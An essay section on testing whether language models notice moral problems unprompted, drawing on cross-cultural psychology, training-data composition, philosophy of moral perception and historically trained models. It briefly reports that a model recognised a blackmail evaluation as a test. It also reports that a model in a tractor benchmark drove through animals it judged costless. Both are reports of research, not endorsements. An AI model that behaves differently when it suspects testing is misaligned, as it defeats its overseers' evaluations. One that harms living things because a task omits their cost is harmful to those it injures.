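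Lazar suggests using records of real agents' work in which something morally relevant is known to have happened. People and AI agents would first identify it together, and researchers would then test whether a model could find it alone. The records would be much more natural material than a vignette. But a model assigned to monitor them would already be looking for moral problems, so the test would not show whether the agent doing the work would have noticed.

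To measure the difference, researchers could give the same agent the same messages and ask it either for only a schedule or for a schedule and anything that matters morally. If the agent found a helper for Ana in 90 per cent of trials when asked about moral concerns and 40 per cent when not, most of its apparent sensitivity would depend on being asked. Some versions should also contain a false lead, such as a colleague bringing a walking stick as a prop for the office play, so that an agent couldn't succeed by raising a concern about everybody.

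The agent must also not detect that it is being tested, which is becoming harder to ensure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised the blackmail test as a test, and Lazar expects the same problem in some of his group's future work. A capable model might suspect a test when it finds one touching remark among 39 dull messages, and it might then search for moral problems as carefully as if someone had told it to.

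## Whose patterns of emotional salience language models inherit

Every test of moral sensitivity relies on somebody's idea of what a model should notice, and most of the tests so far are in English. This matters because people may not notice the same things everywhere. If people learn emotions from paradigm scenarios, as de Sousa thought, those who grew up with different scenarios should differ in what stands out to them. What a model learns from human writing would then depend on who wrote it.

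### Differences in attention

The best-known evidence that cultures differ in attention is a 2001 experiment in which the psychologists Takahiko Masuda and Richard Nisbett showed Japanese and American students animated underwater scenes and asked what they had seen. The Americans usually began with a large fish in the foreground, while the Japanese students usually began with the setting, such as a pond. The Japanese students also said more about the background, about 70 per cent more according to The University Record's *East, West cultures may see things differently, says ISR researcher* and 60 per cent more according to the textbook chapter *Culture and Vision*. Nisbett has argued that East Asians tend to see things as parts of a context, whereas Westerners concentrate on separate objects. If he is right, a Japanese reader of the forty messages might be quicker to connect Ana's stick with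 a remark elsewhere about the stairs.

However, what people report may differ from what they look at. Senzaki, Masuda and Ishii (2014), in *When Is Perception Top-Down and When Is It Not?*, recorded students' eye movements as they watched similar scenes with brightly coloured, fast-moving fish. When 69 students simply watched, Japanese students and Canadians of European descent both looked mostly at the fish, and the researchers found no difference between them. Another 66 students knew they would have to describe each scene for a minute afterwards. Both groups still looked mostly at the fish, but the Japanese students now spent longer on the background than the Canadians. On average, the Japanese students mentioned the background in their first sentence for 4.6 of the eight scenes, compared with 2.7 for the Canadians.

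Senzaki and colleagues think that people direct their attention in culturally specific ways when they have to construct a narrative. Their statistical analysis fits this, but the students spoke after looking, so what they saw may also have affected what they said. Either way, the result matters for language models because they learn from descriptions, not eye movements. People's writing may differ more between cultures than their attention does, and a model would learn the larger difference.

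Evidence for Nisbett's broader theory is mixed. In *Do Easterners and Westerners Differ in Visual Cognition?*, Hakim, Simons and colleagues (2017) repeated three prominent experiments with a much larger sample and found little evidence of consistent differences between American students and Asian students living in the United States. Students who move abroad may not be typical, but David Lacko and colleagues also found no clear divide between East and West when they tested almost a thousand people in 11 countries, according to the University of the Philippines' *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that “Western” respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026). In *Cognitive diversity in context*, however, Carstensen, Cao and colleagues (2024) found differences between American and Chinese children in three of four tasks. These results are not enough to predict that a Japanese reader would notice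 Ana more readily than an American one.

### Differences in anger and shame

Cultures also differ in which situations people connect with an emotion. An American teaching in Japan complained on an internet forum that his school made pupils say "I'm being rude" when they entered the staff room. He thought this would make apologies meaningless. A Japanese woman replied that Japanese people consider it shameful to cause someone trouble or to get help from others. In *Condoned or Condemned*, Boiger, Mesquita and colleagues (2013) use the exchange to show that two people can share some understanding of shame and still disagree on what shame is about.

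Boiger and colleagues collected situations that had made American or Japanese students angry or ashamed. They then asked 163 students to rate how common each situation was and how strongly it would provoke the emotion, both on seven-point scales. For each extra point of anger, Americans rated a situation 0.22 points more common, while Japanese students rated it 0.09 points less common. The researchers suggest that Americans value anger as self-assertion, whereas Japanese people see it as a threat to harmony and arrange their lives to avoid it. Shame showed the opposite pattern, but the effects were tiny (−0.05 for Americans and 0.04 for Japanese students). The students were also estimating how often situations happen, and their estimates may depend on what they notice.

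The two groups differed more clearly in what they found shameful. American students expected more shame when somebody else exposed a personal flaw, and Japanese students expected more when people lost face through their own behaviour, for instance by being overheard talking to themselves. The differences for anger were small and not statistically significant. Students in both countries thought people would be angrier with someone close to them than with a stranger.

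These patterns could affect what a reader notices in the message about Ana. Someone who associates accepting help with shame may realise that sending a schedule to the whole office would reveal that she needs a helper, while someone without that association may assign the helper without considering this. The first reader could still be wrong about Ana, who may not mind.

### Differences in words

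Some apparent differences in moral salience are differences in what people call moral. In *Immorality East and West* (2015), Buchtel, Guan and colleagues asked roughly 600 students in Canada, Australia and China to complete the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…". Killing was among the ten most frequent answers in both Western samples, but Chinese students almost never mentioned it and were much more likely to mention spitting in the street.

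The researchers then gave 480 other students a list of 26 acts. In Beijing, 70 per cent called spitting in the street immoral and 42 per cent called killing a person immoral. Among Westerners the figures were 11 and 81 per cent. For killing, the remaining Beijing students all chose the answer "Wrong, but immoral isn't the best word", perhaps because they thought of murder as a matter for the law. The Chinese word, *bu daode*, seems to be closer to "uncivilised" than "immoral" is. *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming* supports this, finding that English speakers in the United States separate immoral from uncultured behaviour much more sharply than Mandarin speakers in China do.

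In a third study, Buchtel and colleagues asked Chinese and American adults how harmful each act was. The two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.80, so they largely agreed about harm even though they disagreed about which acts to call "immoral" or *bu daode*. So if researchers testing a model asked it in Chinese for the *bu daode* features of a case, it might leave out an assault it had registered as a terrible crime, and they would wrongly conclude that it had missed the assault.

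The meanings of emotion words also vary across languages. In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019), Jackson, Watts and colleagues searched 2,474 languages for words that cover two concepts. Persian, for example, has a word that means both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one that means both grief and anxiety. The researchers used these overlaps to sort 24 emotion concepts into clusters for each of 20 language families, then compared the families on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The average was 0.09 for emotion words, compared with 0.35 for colour words. Geographically closer families tended to have more similar clusters.

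Using one word for two feelings doesn't prove that people confuse them. English speakers say "sorry" both to apologise and to express sympathy, and they usually know which they mean. But Jackson and colleagues also found that either valence or arousal best predicted the clusters in each of the 19 language families they could analyse, valence in 13 and arousal in six.

Claude's emotion vectors differ mainly in valence and arousal, as people's ratings of emotions do. Language families share these dimensions, so the resemblance is poor evidence about whose emotions Claude has learned. Finer groupings would be more informative. For example, some Austronesian languages use one word for pity and love, so researchers could check how close a model's vectors for those two concepts are, and whether the distance changes with the language of the text.

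### What reaches a model

Early language models learned mostly from English. English made up about 93 per cent of the words in the training text of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Meta reported that the training text of Llama 2, released in 2023, was about 90 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. Some developers have since used more text in other languages. Such text made up about 40 per cent of the training data for Apertus, the Swiss model in which van der Ben and colleagues looked for emotion vectors. The companies behind the most capable models generally don't publish these figures.

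A language's share of the training text is only a rough guide to whose patterns a model learns. People in Lagos and Manila also write in English, and people who write online are not typical of everyone who speaks their language. More than two billion people do not use the internet, and surveys of Wikipedia's editors have repeatedly found that the great majority are men. A model trained on such text may learn little about what people who rarely write online find hard.

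Translation makes the training text less diverse than it looks. In 2024 Brian Thompson and colleagues found that machine translation accounts for much of the web's text in less widely used languages. When a program translates an English article into Xhosa, there is more Xhosa online, but the new text contains only what an English-speaking writer thought worth mentioning.

Governments influence the text as well. Waight (2026) reports that the text ChatGPT and Claude produce differs between the languages of countries with less media freedom and those of countries with more. This is consistent with state influence over the media reaching models through their training text, and a case study of China traces how that could happen. People living under censorship may notice an injustice and be unable to publish anything about it, unlike the surgeons who wrote nothing about newborns' pain because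 they had failed to notice it. A model trained only on the published text could not tell whether a subject was missing because people hadn't noticed it or because they couldn't publish it.

In post-training, the people who rate answers add preferences of their own. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22 per cent gave their nationality as Filipino, 22 per cent as Bangladeshi and 17 per cent as American. The contractors were following instructions from a company in San Francisco, and they agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. A model trained on such ratings therefore learns some mixture of the raters' views and the company's, and we can't work out the proportions from nationalities alone.

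### Which patterns models show

The first tests suggested that language models inherit mainly Western patterns. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues gave GPT questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and values. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70. The same year, Shreya Havaldar and colleagues found that models reflected Western norms of emotion even when they answered in other languages. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies.

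In 2025 Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Doris Zhang tested whether the language of a question changes the answers of GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. In one task, described in PsyPost's *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly different*, the models chose a pair of circles to represent the relationship between a person and, for example, a relative or colleague. The pairs ranged from separate to almost completely overlapping. Both models chose more overlap in Chinese than in English, and they also gave more collectivist answers to questionnaires about individualism and collectivism in Chinese.

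In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) doubted that this reflects anything stable. They wrote 30 to 60 items for each of four tasks and gave them in both languages to eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The language of the prompt had no overall effect on any task. A few models answered differently depending on the language in particular tasks, but none did so consistently. When Sun and Wang used the original circles, only ERNIE's choices depended on the language.

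Sun and Wang's scepticism is reasonable, since Lu and colleagues had tested only two models, with as few as four items in some tasks. But Sun and Wang could not repeat the experiment exactly, because Lu and colleagues had not released their items. Sun and Wang also made the models give reasons, which may have evened out the answers. In the task about explaining people's behaviour, they told the models to answer as an average Chinese person would, whichever language the prompt was in, which could easily have hidden an effect of language. The safest conclusion is that changing the language sometimes changes a model's answers, but no one can yet predict how.

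None of these experiments shows whether language changes what a model notices, because a model that chooses between circles or rates a statement is judging something the question has already pointed out. A better test would take half the material from each country, as Boiger and colleagues did. Office workers in Osaka and Leeds could write the messages, and a model could read both sets in both languages, with and without a line saying where the office is. Translating the forty messages into Japanese and comparing the schedules would be a weaker test, because the translation would contain only remarks that English-speaking colleagues had thought worth making.

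Suppose the model found a helper for Ana only in some versions, but could always identify who had trouble walking when asked. Then the language or the place would have changed what was salient to it. If it mentioned her difficulty in every version but sometimes advised leaving her to manage alone, only its judgment about what to do would have changed.

### Whether some things should stand out everywhere

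A universalist can reply that cultural differences matter little as long as a model notices suffering, which stands out to people everywhere. The psychologist Kurt Gray and colleagues have proposed that perceiving harm and suffering is the template for all moral judgement. Buchtel and colleagues argue that their own results count against this, because Chinese participants often used "immoral" for acts they considered less harmful than others on the list. But the universalist can do without Gray's theory as long as people everywhere notice harm, whatever they call it, and the agreement about which acts were harmful supports this.

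That support is limited, because the researchers listed the acts and asked about harm. People who agree, when asked, that an injury is serious may still differ in whose injuries they notice unprompted. The men in de Sousa's example, who killed a sister or daughter after someone had raped her, presumably knew that rape hurts, but they had learned to attend to the family's dishonour instead. The participants were also students and internet users, mostly in large cities, so we can't assume everyone would agree.

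The universalist claim is most plausible for obvious physical pain. Much other suffering depends on what a person has learned to care about, so even someone who thinks all suffering matters equally needs local knowledge to detect it. If a public offer of help would mortify Ana, a model that hasn't learned that such offers can cause shame may hurt her by making one.

This is a reason not to give a model only one culture's pattern. Averaging many patterns has a different drawback. Suppose ten groups of readers score the importance of a detail from 0 to 10. If nine groups give it 1 and the tenth gives it 9, the average is 1.8, and the model will probably pass over something that one group considers vital. Using the highest score would keep the detail, but it would also keep every other detail that any group scores highly, and the model would raise so many concerns that people would stop reading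 them.

A third possibility is that the model switches patterns to suit the people involved, as people may do themselves. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* (2025) reports that students in mainland China who had just seen images of Chinese culture were more likely to explain behaviour by outside circumstances. The researchers also replicated an older finding of this effect with students in Hong Kong, although six other experiments there failed to find it. Switching requires the model to recognise which culture is relevant, which is Ransom's problem of context again. A name and a city are weak evidence, and a model that relied on them would be stereotyping. Ana may have grown up in Lisbon and worked for years in Osaka without getting her attitude to help from either place.

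Switching is more useful for deciding how to respond than for deciding what to notice. A model could look for whatever any of its learned patterns would pick out, as far as its readers' patience allows, and then use what it knows about the people concerned to decide what to do. This is close to de Sousa's advice to let emotions be appropriate to the widest possible range of scenarios. In Ana's case, it might mean asking her privately. If a family shared the views of the men de Sousa saw, a model would need to understand what dishonour means to them to predict what they might do. But if it also adopted their sense of what matters, it would stop noticing that the woman had no choice.

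## Whether learned patterns reach situations that are new

Even a model that drew on every culture's patterns would encounter cases that none of them covers. Cases can be new to different degrees. If a colleague wrote that Ana was "on three legs these days and still lugging crates", only the wording would be new. If the new office had a door that takes two hands to open, the combination might be new, because the model's training text may have covered walking sticks and heavy doors but never the two together.

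A case may also contain a kind of morally relevant feature that no earlier case contained. A clerk organising an office move in 1880 would probably have been pleased to read that the colleague bringing the sandwiches had fully recovered from typhoid. Doctors had not yet established that someone who feels well can carry typhoid and pass it on by preparing food, so nothing the clerk had read or experienced could have taught him that this colleague might endanger the office. The danger mattered for a familiar reason, that it could kill people, but he had no reason to see the colleague's past illness as a sign of it.

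Existing tests of language models cover new wording and, to some extent, new combinations. To test for a new kind of feature, researchers would need a model whose training text stops before people recognised that feature. Researchers have begun to build such models but have used them for other purposes.

### Why past cases may not be enough

The philosophical case for thinking that learned patterns fail in some new situations comes from McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*. He argues that nobody can write down a kind person's outlook as a set of rules. However carefully she drafted the rules, she would meet a case where applying them mechanically struck her as wrong.

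Past cases don't settle how to go on either. McDowell takes an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil learns to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding two. He gets everything right up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008, and sees no difference from what he was doing before. If n is the position in the series, two formulas fit everything he wrote up to 1,000:

f(n) = 2n

g(n) = 2n + 2 × max(0, n − 500)

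At the 501st position, f gives 1,002 and g gives 1,004. No number of earlier examples would have shown which formula the pupil had learned. Similarly, a child may have heard people treat grief as important only when the grieving family was white. "Grieving parents need comfort" and "grieving white parents need comfort" fit those cases equally well.

McDowell quotes Stanley Cavell's explanation of why people mostly extend what they have learned in the same way. They share interests, feelings, a sense of humour, and a sense of what is outrageous and what is similar to what. This shared background lets a pupil learn from a few examples and apply the lesson to new ones. McDowell applies the idea to salience. Someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend because the friend's trouble stands out to her from all the other facts about the evening. He thinks no ranking of concerns drawn up in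 advance could pick out the right fact every time. On this view, a learner that lacked people's shared concerns might agree with them about every past case and still disagree about the next one.

The argument shows that every learner needs some preference among the possible ways of continuing, which machine-learning researchers call an inductive bias. It doesn't show that the preference has to be felt. A calculator adding 2 gives 1,002 after 1,000 without sharing any human feelings. McDowell could reply that 1,002 is correct only within a practice that people share. That would support the constitutive reading, on which human responses help to make an answer right, but a machine might still give the right answer reliably.

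McDowell argues mainly against the idea that good people apply a rulebook, and language models don't apply one either. They learn similarities from an enormous number of cases, so they may pick up much of people's sense of which cases are alike. Experiments are needed to determine whether they pick up enough of it to handle new cases.

### What Huckleberry Finn noticed

Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884) contains a well-known example of feeling leading someone to act against his moral education. Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery, but his conscience was formed by a slave-owning society, so he feels guilty for robbing Jim's owner and sets out to turn Jim in. When two men hunting runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck says he is white. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

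Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, treats Huck's case as a contest between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy wins. Huck decides to stop bothering about right and wrong and do whatever is handiest, without ever concluding that slavery is wrong. According to *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), a reply to the essay, Bennett holds that sympathy can also conflict with a good morality, and that its victory over morality is a victory of irrationality over reason.

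The philosopher Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), she argues that Huck has come to see Jim as a person during their time together, though he never puts it that way to himself. On her view, his reluctance to betray Jim is a response to a good reason, even though he takes it for weakness. Her reading fits well with a later scene, in which Huck hears Jim mourning for his wife and children and decides that Jim must care about his family as much as white people do about theirs, though this seems strange to him. On both readings, Huck notices Jim's situation in a way that his education would have prevented.

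A model trained on the writing of Huck's society would learn what he was taught but would lack his time on the raft. Its training text would repeatedly describe runaways as lost property. But the text would also contain some of the facts that could correct this view. Slave owners, whose only aim was to get runaways back, placed newspaper advertisements that identified them by their scars or suggested that a man had probably gone to find his wife. In 1839 the abolitionists Theodore Weld, Angelina Grimké and Sarah Grimké published a collection of such material as evidence of slavery's cruelty.

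To notice what Weld and the Grimkés noticed, a model would have to connect these advertisements with what it had read about the grief of separated white families, even though many writers in its training text denied that the two were related. This would be a new combination of familiar features, so it is not obviously beyond a system without feeling. But the model would also need some tendency to give the connection more weight than the denials. Huck's affection for Jim gave him that tendency.

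### Wrongs that people's feelings missed

Huck is weak evidence for the power of sympathy, because he is fictional and Twain published the novel almost twenty years after the United States abolished slavery. John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", was a real person in a similar position. He captained slave ships in the early 1750s and spent months at sea with the people he was selling. He wrote loving letters to his wife on those voyages, so he did not lack feeling. Yet he later said he had no scruples about the trade at the time, and he did not condemn it in print until 1788.

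Bennett's two other examples show how beliefs can defeat sympathy. Heinrich Himmler, who helped organise the murder of Europe's Jews, acknowledged that the killing was hard on his men and praised them for bearing it. He treated sympathy as a temptation to resist. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards believed that God torments sinners in hell for ever, and he seems not to have needed to resist any sympathy for them.

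Feeling helps even less when a harm is distant or its cause is unfamiliar. The clerk's goodwill towards his colleague would only have made him gladder about the sandwiches. The chemist Svante Arrhenius, who calculated in 1896 how carbon dioxide warms the earth, later welcomed the better weather he expected from the warming. People needed measurements to see how much damage it would do.

This record also creates a difficulty for McDowell. If shared concerns keep people going on in the same way, they can also lead a whole society to make the same moral mistakes. McDowell takes his picture of the virtuous person from Aristotle, who thought some people were slaves by nature. Most people have been bad at noticing wrongs that everyone around them accepted, so a machine could match them without being good at it.

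### Learning that extends to new cases

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, is more hopeful about what a learner can do with past cases. Children learn to understand an unlimited number of new sentences after hearing a limited number, with little explicit instruction. Railton thinks they learn ethics in much the same way. By trying to predict what people will do, they build a model of other people's goals and beliefs, which they also use to recognise harm and unfairness. By the age of three or four, children in a range of cultures resist an adult's rule if they think it is unduly harmful or unfair, and give that as their reason.

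Railton argues that a machine could learn this way too. It would not need human-like feelings, as long as it could model people's inner states and give weight to their goals for their own sake. He also describes affect functionally, as a capacity to combine information and redirect attention, memory and motivation together. Engineers might want to copy that function whether or not the result feels anything, so his view leaves room for functional emotions.

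Railton's classroom polls suggest how such learning might handle unfamiliar cases. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. About 80 per cent of his students say you should switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person, but about 75 per cent say you should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Some psychologists attribute the difference to an automatic reaction against killing with your own muscles. Railton tests this with two variations. In one, you beckon a man onto the track, where his body stops the trolley. In the other, you wave the five workers off the track, but another man follows the same signal and steps onto it.

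Neither beckoning nor waving involves physical force, yet 60 to 70 per cent of students say one should not beckon, while 70 to 90 per cent say one should wave. Most would also trust a roommate less for pushing or beckoning, but not for switching or waving. Railton suggests that the students ask themselves what kind of person would do such a thing. If so, they are sorting new cases by something deeper than whether the act involves pushing.

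Railton admits that these polls are only suggestive. They also show only that the students are consistent, not that they are right. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a reply to his earlier work, argues that even if people's intuitions come from sophisticated learning, philosophers still need reasons to trust them. Railton remarks that answers to the trolley problem have hardly changed since the 1970s, while opinions about interracial marriage have changed dramatically. People who disapproved of such marriages presumably had the same capacity to learn. He also accepts that as children become more socially sophisticated, they start to favour their own group.

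The comparison with language has another weakness when the learner is a text predictor. A child who misunderstands a sentence often finds out because someone reacts unexpectedly. In pretraining, a language model is wrong only when the text differs from its prediction. If no author ever objected to a practice, a model that also raises no objection has made no error, so pretraining does not directly train it to notice anything wrong with the practice. It could learn to notice only as a side effect of learning something else, such as how people behave when they are in pain.

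### How far the tests of models go

Models seem to handle new wording better than new ways of presenting a dilemma or asking for a verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that superficial edits to everyday dilemmas had little effect on whom models blamed. Changing the story's point of view had more effect, as did changing whether the model gave its verdict before or after its explanation. The changes in verdict were concentrated in borderline cases.

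*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to test models on new combinations. It used 148 short cases about whether someone may break a rule, and the researchers invented one of the rules so that models could not have seen it. The rule forbids children at a summer camp to "cannonball" into the pool. In some versions it protects artwork from splashes, and in others it protects other children from noise. In one case, a girl is so small that she makes no loud noise when she jumps, but she still makes a big splash. When the rule protected the artwork, only 32 per cent of people said she could jump. Remembering that camps ban cannonballs would not produce this answer, because the answer depends on the rule's purpose.

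Jin and colleagues predicted people's answers better by prompting a model to reason in steps based on a theory of how people think about exceptions. This method beat seven existing models by 6.2 per cent on F1, a score that penalises both missed exceptions and false ones. Those models are now obsolete, but the study's design still separates memory from understanding. It doesn't test whether a model can notice what matters, since each question states the rule and describes the possible exception.

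*MoralReason* (2025) went further and trained models to reason within a particular ethical theory, using 680 ambiguous scenarios, then tested them on scenarios outside the training set. On a normalised scale, agreement with the theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules. Models can evidently apply a learned way of reasoning to new cases. But a utilitarian who has never thought of counting animals can apply the theory faultlessly and still leave them out every time. Finding the relevant features may be harder than reasoning about them, as it was for some models in the 2025 experiment with unpublished stories.

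*HarvestBench* (2026), the test in which fuel could outweigh animals' lives, comes closer to testing this. Each model drives a tractor after a briefing on what different obstacles would cost. Claude Sonnet 5 reported driving through a duck with "no harm to tractor" and through a mouse at "no cost". It had registered the animals but counted only the costs in the briefing, much as Huck's conscience counted only the loss to Jim's owner. GPT-5.6 Terra spared the most animals without using the words "moral" or "welfare" in its roughly 940 messages about obstacles. Researchers therefore can't measure what a model treats as important by how much it moralises. Cruelty to animals is also an old subject in human writing, so the test involves at most a new combination of familiar elements.

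### Models trained only on old text

Models trained only on old text could help researchers study this question further. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, and a "modern twin" with the same design trained on the web. Talkie can go a little beyond its sources. After seeing a few example programs, it wrote some correct but very simple ones of its own, although digital computers did not exist in 1930. In one case, it produced a program to decode a cipher by changing a plus sign in the encoding program to a minus.

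On moral questions, talkie tends to answer like its sources. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had talkie and GPT-5.5 complete 12 sentences about practices such as contraception, the death penalty and paid work for married women, and the two models gave opposing answers on ten. Talkie completed a sentence about interracial marriage with "unsuccessful", and the reason it gave was that racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage". The researchers chose contested topics, so the models' answers might differ less on morality in general.

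Some people who talked to talkie in the same experiment pointed out that it endorsed equality in the abstract but did not extend it to particular groups. Many of the writers it had learned from did the same. This observation came from informal conversation, and nobody measured it. Railton's account gives reason to hope that a good enough learner would notice the inconsistency for itself.

Models in other languages also reproduce the outlook of their sources. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a classical Chinese model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank. In *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), two models trained on Polish text from before 1918 continued a period phrase about "the Jewish question" in the style of a newspaper column of the time, and the smaller one produced a stock antisemitic character. After a neutral opening, the larger one wrote a birth notice that mentioned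 no ethnic group. Because the first prompt invited the prejudice, the result shows what the models can imitate, but not what they would overlook in a task that didn't invite it.

These models are also unreliable stand-ins for the people of their time. *Chronologic* (2026) warns that a model of historical texts may not be a model of the minds that wrote them. Yakura and colleagues add that surviving documents over-represent literate people with connections to institutions. For example, the bill of sale for an enslaved man is much more likely to have survived than his own account of the sale.

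### A decisive test

None of these experiments tested whether a model notices a wrong that its training text does not identify as wrong. Researchers could test this with the practice of operating on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic. They could train two identical models on text from before 1931, but remove from one model's text every passage that objects to the practice or says that newborns feel pain in surgery. Both models' training text would still include surgeons' notes and parents' descriptions of babies who scream when something hurts them.

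Each model would then get an ordinary task, such as ordering supplies for a day's operations from forty notes. In one version, a note says that a newborn will have no anaesthetic. In a second, the patient is an adult, and in a third, the surgeon leaves out a routine item that can be safely omitted, such as a spare tray. Neither the instructions nor the notes would mention ethics. The researchers would record how often the model questions the omission, then ask it separately whether the baby would feel pain.

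In an invented example, the model without the objections questions the omission in 80 per cent of trials for the adult, 60 per cent for the newborn and 5 per cent for the tray. It would then have noticed something that its sources did not mark. If the figure for the newborn were 6 per cent, the learned pattern would not have extended to the newborn. If the model rarely questioned the omission even for the adult, it would be bad at the task, and the test would show nothing about new wrongs. The second model, which has the objections, would show how much difference written objections make.

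The researchers could then repeat the test while weakening the model's "compassionate" vector, and use unrelated vectors as a control. If the model stopped noticing the newborn only when the "compassionate" vector was weakened, the epistemic reading would still be defensible in a version that counts functional emotions as emotions. If weakening the model's emotion vectors made no difference, even that version would be in doubt.

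Modern knowledge could distort the result. Talkie learned some details of the Second World War because its filter missed some later documents. Levine and colleagues also used Claude to judge its answers during post-training, which could teach it present-day ideas about what deserves a mention. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter method, in which the model learns to follow instructions from answers that contain only words from a historical source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the". But a modern model helped write some of the questions, so researchers would have to check those too.

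Even this test might involve only a new combination, since pain was familiar and only recognising who felt it was new. A clearer case of novelty would be a model that had read nothing later than 1880 and questioned the sandwiches. But it would have to work out that healthy people can carry typhoid, which is a medical discovery, and moral sensitivity alone would not be enough for that. Researchers also can't write a test for a wrong that nobody has recognised yet. If a model objected to something that people today consider harmless, researchers would score the objection as a false alarm, and they might be making Newton's mistake.
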